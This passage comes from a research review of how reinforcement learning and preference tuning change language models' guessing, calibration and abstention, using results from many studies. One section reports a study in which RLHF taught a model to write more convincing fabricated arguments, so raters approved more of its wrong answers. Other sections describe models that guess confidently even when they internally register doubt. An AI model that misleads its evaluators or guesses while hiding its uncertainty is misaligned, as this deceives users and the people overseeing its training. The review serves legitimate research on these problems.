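To show that human preferences penalise abstention, a study would need raters to compare "I don't know" with both a correct answer and a wrong one, because the strengths of the two preferences together determine when abstaining is rewarded more than guessing. The raters would also have to see questions that the model can't answer, because preferring an answer to an abstention is sensible on ordinary questions. None of the audits above made these comparisons. They give much stronger support to the claim that text reward models penalise hedging than to the claim that human preferences penalise abstention.

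### Wrong answers that raters approve

Raters who miss errors can encourage guessing even if they aren't biased against answers that express uncertainty. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after training. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They then gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes to judge each answer.

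One run used a reward model trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. RLHF raised the share of answers that readers approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, readers approved 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. With a reward model trained on judgements of this task, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so in both cases readers ended up approving more wrong answers than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

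These numbers give a direct estimate of how often raters catch errors, which fell from 59% to 35% in the task-specific run. Under the earlier formula for imperfect raters, with an error penalty of 3, that drop would lower the confidence threshold from about 58% to 28%. Collecting new ratings after training could therefore make the reward favour guessing more than it did at the start.

The model's arguments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong option. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence more convincing. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead in a comparison run, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled readers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was responsible for the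 change.

The model had to choose one of two options, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have guessed instead of abstaining. Three minutes is also a short time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Readers would probably be harder to persuade if they had more time, or if the question had a short answer that was easy to check.

### Whether the bias reaches the trained model

A biased reward need not produce an equally biased model. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but it lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error in most of their tests. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO reduced the error from 44% to 26% and raised accuracy from 55% to 74%. The calibration error stayed close to the share of wrong answers, which is the pattern expected when a model's stated confidence is near 100% on every question, both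 before and after training. Its confidence became more accurate because its mathematics improved.

The reward model's strong preference for high confidence had only a small effect on Mistral-7B's calibration when the model answered directly. Ordinary PPO raised calibration error on five of the six benchmarks, by less than two percentage points each time.

The effect was larger when some training prompts asked for confidence. Leng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO again with the same Llama reward model, adding a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error was 22.2%, compared with 17.3% in the first run, and discrimination fell almost to chance. On TruthfulQA, calibration error was 55%, compared with 43%. The reward model had the same bias in the first run, but those prompts never asked for the confidence scores it would have rewarded.

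The preference for hedged image descriptions also carried over to a trained model. Liang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges in its responses after DPO on the VLFeedback pairs. On one benchmark, the share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. Hedges were common in those training pairs, so DPO had many examples to learn from.

Fein and colleagues did not examine whether the penalty on hedging in their five reward models makes models trained with them hedge less. The other results suggest that this depends on which responses a model generates during training, since PPO can reinforce or discourage only those. If the model almost never generates "I don't know", the reward model's score for that reply has little effect.

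## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

One of the first large RLHF projects produced models that made up less information, although its developers had not set out to reward abstention. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document. InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from.

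That is a large improvement, but we can learn little from it about guessing. In these tasks the right information is already in the prompt, so a model can make fewer errors by staying close to the text, without saying "I don't know". The comparison also combines supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, so we can't tell how much each contributed. InstructGPT still made up facts sometimes, and it still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

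Later comparisons looked at calibration and abstention, which don't always change with the error rate. A model can make fewer mistakes while becoming more overconfident and abstaining as often as before.

### Overconfidence that a temperature can correct

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that an assistant trained with RLHF appeared very miscalibrated. This didn't surprise them, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. They then raised the model's temperature, a number that divides its log probabilities before they are converted back to probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. At 2.5, which they used throughout, an answer with a 95% probability and only one rival drops to about 76%.

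Adjusting the temperature alone largely fixed the calibration on several tests. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that such an adjustment can't repair.

The earlier formula for the optimum of RLHF suggests when a single temperature should be enough to reverse training's effect on the odds between answers. If the reward gap between two answers is proportional to the starting model's log odds, training raises those odds to a fixed power, and a temperature equal to that power reverses the change exactly. If the reward favours one wrong answer regardless of the starting odds, no single temperature will reverse the change for every question.

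Temperature scaling still corrects most of the calibration error in some newer models. In *DiCal* (2026), a temperature fitted to labelled questions cuts Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on MMLU from 10.8% to 1.5%. But the shift after RLHF varies, so Xie, Chen and colleagues predict a separate temperature for each token in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). They report calibration 10–50% better than earlier methods.

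However, adjusting the temperature doesn't change which answer is most probable, so a model that always gives its top answer will make the same guesses after the correction. The correction only helps if someone uses the probabilities, for instance to withhold answers below a threshold.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its probabilities. Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature as far as they could, and their models still produced emphatic phrases more often than hedges. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the probabilities GPT-4 stated when asked were better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

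### Doubt that survives RLHF

An overconfident model may still be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024), Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama 2 models with the versions Meta had trained with RLHF. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. The RLHF versions were more confident and gave less varied answers.

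The spread still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the spread's discrimination score rose from 0.78 before RLHF to 0.85 after. On CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, it fell from 0.89 to 0.78. The RLHF model needed an outside rule to withhold answers based on the spread. When the rule withheld the most uncertain quarter of its TriviaQA answers, accuracy on the rest was 92.6%, compared with 84.4% overall.

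Tomani and colleagues also counted hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". These counts distinguished unanswerable questions, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", from answerable ones, with a discrimination score of 0.69 before RLHF and 0.75 after. With the RLHF model, a cut-off on the count could catch nearly half the unanswerable questions while wrongly flagging 10% of the answerable ones. (The method counts words without adjusting for length, so longer replies could explain part of the signal.)

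But hedge words hardly helped to identify wrong answers to answerable questions. On TriviaQA, their discrimination score after RLHF was 0.51, about the same as chance. Llama 2 hedged more on obviously odd questions, such as one about Einstein's iPhone, but that didn't help users spot its guesses on ordinary-looking ones, such as one about an obscure person's birthday.

### Errors, calibration and abstention in the same models

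In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured all three effects in four open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of training. The table compares each model after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning, which used DPO or a closely related method.

Moon gave the models 1,000 short factual questions, told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and set the credit for abstaining at 0.75. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3. Moon measured overconfidence on 500 separate multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence was the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy.

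| Model | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 33% → 15% | 48% → 70% | 18 → 26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% → 44% | 3% → 3% | 10 → 24 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 38% → 34% | 5% → 6% | 19 → 25 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 50% → 46% | 7% → 12% | 16 → 25 |

(The shares of wrong answers are approximate. They follow from Moon's scores and abstention rates, because the score is the share correct minus three times the share wrong.)

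Preference tuning reduced wrong answers and increased overconfidence in all four models. OLMo 3 gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more, but it also lost some correct answers that way. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 abstained about as often as before, and about three percentage points of their answers changed from wrong to correct.

After preference tuning, the models were more overconfident but abstained at least as often as before, so the overconfidence column alone does not show that they guessed more. Fitting a temperature can also correct most of the increase in overconfidence. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed, and after Moon fitted a temperature to each checkpoint, calibration error differed between the two stages by at most 1.5 points.

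This is some evidence against the simple account that reward models penalise hedging and so produce models that never abstain. The four tests are not independent, though, because OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share nearly the same recipe. Preference tuning also did not solve the problem, since every checkpoint still scored worse under Moon's rule than a model that abstained on every question.

### When the benchmark score becomes the reward

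In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used RLVR with binary rewards to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. With every problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third, SelfAware, contained factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" All four models abstained less often after training. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

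The training problems were meant to be answerable, so the fall on unanswerable questions suggests that a habit of answering learned in training carried over.

Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini created these, for example by deleting a key condition or making it ambiguous. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares models after standard training with models trained on this mixture.

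| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on MATH-500 (answerable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, and at 30% its average abstention rate on the three sets reached about 90%. With the 10% mixture, accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by no more than five points, though it fell by up to ten on one small set of competition problems. Larger shares reduced accuracy further. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45%.

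The SelfAware results may look better than they are. This test used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and the answerable questions in the other tests were all mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing elsewhere. Song and colleagues show that the tendency to abstain spread from mathematics to factual questions, but not that the models could tell which factual questions to answer.

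Their unanswerable problems also differ from questions a model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge. A problem with a missing condition is unanswerable for everyone, so a developer can label it once and use it to train any model. One model may know a stranger's birthday and another may not, so the reward for abstaining has to depend on what the model knows.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions that call for abstention. It combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which have false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

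Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at each stage of training, starting with the pretrained base model. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then declined after RLVR. But on questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning can't be responsible for the whole problem.

They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Both were trained to imitate written-out reasoning, so this comparison shows the effect of training for reasoning in general. Only the Tülu 3 comparison isolates RLVR. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse. Reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem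 but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

In Moon's tests, Tülu 3's abstention rate fell only from 6% to 5% in the last stage of training. This doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' findings, because Moon's questions all had answers and Tülu 3 already abstained too rarely for the rate to fall much. RLVR's effect on abstention is clearest for unanswerable questions, and there is much less evidence about answerable questions that a model can't answer correctly.

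RLVR can also change when a model's confidence is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with binary rewards and measured its confidence before and after it reasoned. After training, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse at separating problems it would solve from problems it would fail, and the discrimination score fell from 0.59 to 0.32. A score below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail.

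Confidence was more useful when measured after the model had reasoned. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which was right 57.4% of the time. Counting only the most confident 10% of solutions raised this to 62.8%, while the same filter barely helped the original model. A system that decides whether to abstain before the model reasons could therefore do badly after RLVR. Deciding after the model reasons looks more promising, though choosing among solutions to one problem is easier than recognising that all of them are wrong.

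### What else changes between two checkpoints

The comparisons of InstructGPT with GPT-3 and of Llama 2 before and after RLHF also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning. Moon and Kirichenko separate the stages, but their preference stage uses DPO rather than reinforcement learning. There is therefore less evidence on RLHF in the strict sense than the number of studies suggests.

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce calibration by itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to the model from each training stage of Tülu 3 and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Wrong answers with this much confidence rose from 0.28% of all responses in the base model to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. Confident correct answers also became more common, but the share of confident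 answers that were wrong still rose, from about 4% in the base model to 8%, 12% and 13% after each later stage. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether training raised or lowered accuracy in some other models, so the direction of its results is more reliable than their size.

The prompt format can account for much of an apparent training effect. Huang and colleagues found 18 confident errors in the base version of LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 637 in the trained version with its usual chat format and 108 without it. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights, but removing the chat format eliminated about 85% of the increase for LLaMA-3-8B, about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B.

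Answer length also affects measured confidence. A fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B made 13 confident errors, against 186 for its base model. This drop does not necessarily reflect greater caution, because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and the less predictable ordinary words in them lowered its average token probability.

Abstention rates can mislead in similar ways. An early checkpoint of SmolLM3 hit the length limit in 99% of its replies under Moon's 75% rule, and the grader counted many of the unfinished replies as abstentions. That checkpoint scored +0.16, while the next one, which had learned to finish its answers, scored −1.08. For a version of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted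 1%.

The wording of the instructions can affect how often models abstain more than a stage of training does. When Moon added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention across the 12 checkpoints rose from 20% to 91%. The largest change from preference tuning was 22 points.

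## Training experiments that reward "I don't know"

In the experiments below, researchers trained the same model several times with different rewards for "I don't know" and for wrong answers, which avoided the ambiguity of comparing checkpoints.

R-Tuning (2024), a supervised method, came before most of these experiments. It finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. The model learns to abstain, but not always on the right questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, even though it could solve 83% of them before that training.

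### A penalty for wrong answers

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes a small change to RLVR called Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. Setting L to zero restores the usual binary reward. By the threshold formula, a model trained with L = 1 should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 10, the threshold rises to 91%.

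They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B at each of five penalties, using the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. All the copies started from the same short warm-up, which taught the response format. The table shows the results on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Penalty L | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
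| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points and that of wrong answers by only 2.5. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer loses ten points, because the L = 10 model then earns about 0.35 points per question, compared with 0.30 for the L = 5 model and −0.26 for the L = 0 model.

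The L = 1 model abstained mostly on problems it was likely to get wrong. On 154 problems, it abstained in at least half of its attempts. The L = 0 model, which almost always answers, was right only 34% of the time on those problems, compared with 88% overall. Some of the abstentions therefore gave up a correct answer, but at L = 1 a 34% chance of being right is too low to justify answering.

Medical exam questions depend more on knowledge and less on reasoning than mathematics problems do, so they are closer to the problem of guessing a stranger's birthday. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 multiple-choice questions from the medical dataset MedMCQA, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. With no penalty, the model got half the questions right and half wrong. With L = 1, it got 32% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on 46%. It abstained on 93% with L = 5 and on nearly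 everything with L = 10. The results were similar on MedQA, whose questions are much longer clinical cases that the model hadn't trained on.

The medical model was worse than the mathematics model at picking which questions to skip. On questions where the L = 1 model usually abstained, the L = 0 model was right 38% of the time, not far below its 50% average. Penalties can make a model abstain more often, but a model that can't predict which of its answers are right will also withhold many correct ones.

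The medical prompts stated the penalty, but this had little effect before penalty training. Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

### One model or several

A developer would probably prefer one model that adjusts to the penalty each question states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing the penalty L at random for each mathematics problem and putting it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the adjustable model, which therefore seems to have learned mostly one compromise policy.

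They also combined the separate models into a cascade. Each problem goes first to the most cautious model (L = 10). Whenever a model abstains, the problem passes to the one with the next lower penalty, ending with L = 0. The L = 10 model answers most problems, so a problem needs 1.58 queries on average. The cascade got 90.0% of the MATH problems right and 10.0% wrong, which is close to a majority vote over 16 attempts by the L = 0 model (91.1% and 8.9%).

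The cascade saves computation but doesn't prevent guessing, because the last model answers problems that four others have declined. Ending it at L = 1 gives 88.5% correct, 4.6% abstained and 6.9% wrong, which is about as good as the L = 1 model alone.

Asking the same model again after an abstention helped more on logic puzzles, in which the solver works out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with L = 1 got 77.5% of the puzzles right on its first attempt, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong. With up to 64 attempts, it got 92.5% right and 7% wrong, compared with 84% right for a model trained without a penalty. Some of its abstentions evidently came from an unlucky line of reasoning, which a new attempt could fix. A new attempt is less likely to supply a fact the model never learned.

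### The same reward on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained models with L = 1 on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. Another language model judged each answer against a reference answer. The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it had to answer from memory.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
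|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% | 15% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 47% | 34% |
| RLHF | 21% | 22% | 58% |
| Binary reward | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31% | 49% | 21% |

The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered correct answers by about one point. The binary reward increased correct answers, but it also stopped the model from abstaining, so wrong answers rose by ten points. When the models could read the web pages, the three-valued reward raised correct answers from 38% to 44% and cut wrong answers from 54% to 19%.

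The training algorithm makes several attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose eight attempts include one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, so the abstentions, which score 0, are above average and training makes them more likely. If five answers were correct and one wrong, the average would be +0.5 and training would make abstentions less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its correct ones, and nobody has to determine beforehand what it knows.

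Wei and colleagues also tried establishing which questions the model could answer before training it. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and gave a full point for abstaining if none was right. This worked slightly less well than the plain reward, with 22% of answers wrong on CRAG instead of 19%. They suggest that the labels went out of date as training changed what the model could answer.

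Larger models had less room to improve. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, wrong answers fell from 29% to 21% and correct answers stayed at about 51%.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward r for abstaining. Answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, so r = 0 corresponds to the three-valued reward with L = 1. A negative r penalizes abstaining, but less than a wrong answer. They trained two small models on about 8,000 questions, including some from MedMCQA.

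| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen-3-4B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45% / 7% / 49% | 65% / 7% / 27% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 0% / 51% | 61% / 0% / 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 7% / 46% | 60% / 7% / 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 78% / 6% | 56% / 16% / 27% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% / 0% | 48% / 41% / 10% |

Raising the reward for abstaining made both models abstain more, but at r = 0.3 Granite abstained on every question while Qwen still answered more than half. A developer therefore can't copy a setting from one model to another.

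The improvement is also smaller than the fall in errors suggests. At r = 0, Qwen gave as many wrong answers as before training and fewer correct ones. At r = 0.3, it gave far fewer wrong answers, but its correct answers fell by the same number, so its net score stayed at about +38. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction.

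Wei and colleagues varied the same reward on CRAG. Values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave 27%, 19% and 16% wrong answers, with 58%, 57% and 51% correct. They recommend zero because it produced the highest net score. But net score treats errors and abstentions the same way the zero reward does, so we expect it to favour the model trained with that reward. Someone who weights errors three times as heavily would choose 0.5.

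On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with r = −0.25, it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this model was correct on 35% of problems, abstained on 39% and was wrong on 26%. When they started from R-Tuning instead, the model was correct on 21% and wrong on 34%, perhaps because it was already abstaining on about 60% of questions when reinforcement learning began.

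However, the run in which the model never abstained had the best net score of the three. Correct answers rose from 46% to 66% and wrong ones fell from 54% to 34% because the model got better at mathematics. When a model can still learn to solve the problems, teaching it to abstain may be less useful than teaching it to solve them.

### Saying what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a more useful kind of abstention, in which the model also explains why it can't answer. On an unanswerable problem, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y, a bare "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly naming what is missing earns another 0.7. A second language model checks the explanation against a reference.

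The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mix of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On their own test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%, and in 55% of cases the model also correctly identified what made the question unanswerable. On answerable questions, correct answers rose from 49% to 57%, abstentions rose from 19% to 20%, and wrong answers fell from 32% to 22%.

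Fine-tuning on the examples accounts for much of this. After fine-tuning alone, the model abstained on 52% of unanswerable questions and explained 37% correctly. Prompting a larger model can also achieve a lot. With five examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B abstained on 66% and explained 60% correctly. The trained model also improved less on Abstain-QA, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, where abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40%.

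The reward used by Liang, Zhai and Kang discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question. On these questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. A model that can't solve the problem should therefore always guess, and it has a stronger incentive to do so than under binary grading. The researchers included the penalty to keep the model from abstaining too often. When they removed it, the model abstained on 36% of answerable questions and got only 46% right.

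### Preference pairs that include abstentions

RLHF learns from comparisons, and an abstention can be one of the responses compared. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, created such comparisons automatically for Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model that Meta had already trained with RLHF. They sampled several answers to each question and chose a pair as follows:

- If every answer was right, they preferred a correct answer to a refusal.
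- If some were right, they preferred a correct answer to a wrong one.
- If none was right, they preferred a refusal to a wrong answer.

They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF. For comparison, they ran ordinary RLHF with a reward model trained only on public data about which responses people find helpful. In the table, the original model had a system prompt that encouraged caution.

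| Training | Arithmetic: correct / abstained / wrong | TriviaQA: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% / 45% / 31% | 42% / 21% / 36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 27% / 32% / 41% | 52% / 12% / 37% |
| RLKF | 32% / 56% / 12% | 50% / 32% / 18% |

On trivia questions, training with RLKF led to half as many wrong answers as ordinary RLHF and nearly as many correct ones. This is good evidence that RLHF can reduce guessing when the comparisons favour abstention on questions the model can't answer.

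Checking the sampled answers normally requires an answer key, but Xu and colleagues did not use one for GSM8K. They preferred an answer when more than half of the samples agreed, and a refusal otherwise. RLKF and ordinary RLHF both got 17% of the problems right, but RLKF got 40% wrong, compared with 57% for ordinary RLHF. Agreement is a weaker signal than an answer key because a model can repeat the same mistake.

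They also tested whether the reward models preferred a refusal to a wrong answer on questions beyond the language model's ability, which the audits of preference data did not test. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the wrong answer higher about half the time in arithmetic and 73% of the time on GSM8K. Training on the new pairs reduced those figures to 15% and 35%. The original figures suggest that ordinary preference data do little to discourage guessing, although they come from a reward model and not directly from the people whose choices it was trained on.

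It is unclear whether preference pairs work better than a direct reward. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO with the three-valued reward on arithmetic, and the resulting model gave 32% wrong answers, no better than the original. Wei and colleagues found that the three-valued reward worked better with Llama-3.1-8B. Answering from memory, the RLKF model got 25% of questions right and 35% wrong, compared with 31% and 21% for the model trained with the three-valued reward. Each team found its own method was better, and the two used different models and algorithms. The PPO run was also short, a single pass over 3,000 arithmetic problems.

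DPO can learn from similar pairs without a reward model. For each question the model had missed in all 256 attempts, Wei and colleagues marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer. When the model could read web pages, one round of DPO reduced wrong answers only from 54% to 51%. With new pairs each round, the figure fell to 32% after three rounds but rose to 43% after a fourth. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring the model's latest responses, which may explain the difference.

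*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024), by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, uses DPO, a form of preference training, to make answers more factual. Wei and colleagues point out that many such methods don't explicitly teach a model when to abstain.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also let the model answer every question and reward it for stating how likely it is to be right. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. Under the Brier score, a common example, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

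Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this charge to the ordinary reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when right and loses 0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and loses 0.09 when wrong, an average of +0.09, which is the highest average any stated confidence can earn.

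When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², where p is the chance of being right. The reward rises with p, so it also favors the model's best answer. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero a deliberately wrong answer gets with 0% confidence.

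*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem, because the rewarded step begins after the model has given its answer. Training then affects only the confidence the model states.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The last two columns give averages over six other datasets.

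| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Calibration error elsewhere | Discrimination elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 40% | 53% | 0.54 | 40% | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63% | 37% | 0.50 | 46% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62% | 3% | 0.69 | 21% | 0.68 |

After training with the binary reward, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR made the confidence informative about correctness with almost no loss of accuracy. The earlier methods PPO-M and PPO-C had not improved this separation on CommonsenseQA.

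The RLCR model answers every question and gets 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so it still needs a confidence cut-off below which its answers are withheld. Mohamadi and colleagues applied such a cut-off to an RLCR-style model on their MATH problems, setting it at the threshold for each penalty. At L = 1, the model got 87% right and 7% wrong, almost the same as the model they had trained with that penalty. At L = 10, where the cut-off was 91%, both models got about 3% wrong, but the RLCR-style model got only 43% right, compared with 63% for the model trained with the penalty. Many of the RLCR-style model's correct answers were withheld because their stated confidence was below the cut-off.

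A single model that states its confidence can be used with any penalty for wrong answers, while Reinforced Hesitation requires training a new model for each penalty. Stating confidence therefore looks more practical when the penalty for a wrong answer is about as large as the reward for a correct one, and direct training on a specific penalty looks better when the penalty is much larger.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

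A system can also decide to abstain while the model is still working on a problem. *Knowing When to Quit* leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small neural network, called a probe, to read the model's internal activations. After each token, the probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a chosen level, the system stops and abstains.

To train the probe, the researchers let a model finish many solutions, checked the final answers, and labelled every point in each solution with its eventual outcome. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it answered them all. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, while methods that abstained only before the reasoning began or at a fixed point in it reached at most 34%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% when it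 answered everything to 91% on the remaining problems.

Those are extreme settings. Phi-3-mini's correct answers fell from 16% to about 6% of all problems, and its wrong answers fell from 84% to about 4%. The probe also worked on problems from a dataset it hadn't been trained on, so it probably detects something more general than the subject of the question. The system usually stopped in the first half of a solution, so it saved computation and avoided errors. The computational savings would be smaller on short factual questions, where there is little reasoning to interrupt.

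### Which results concern RLHF

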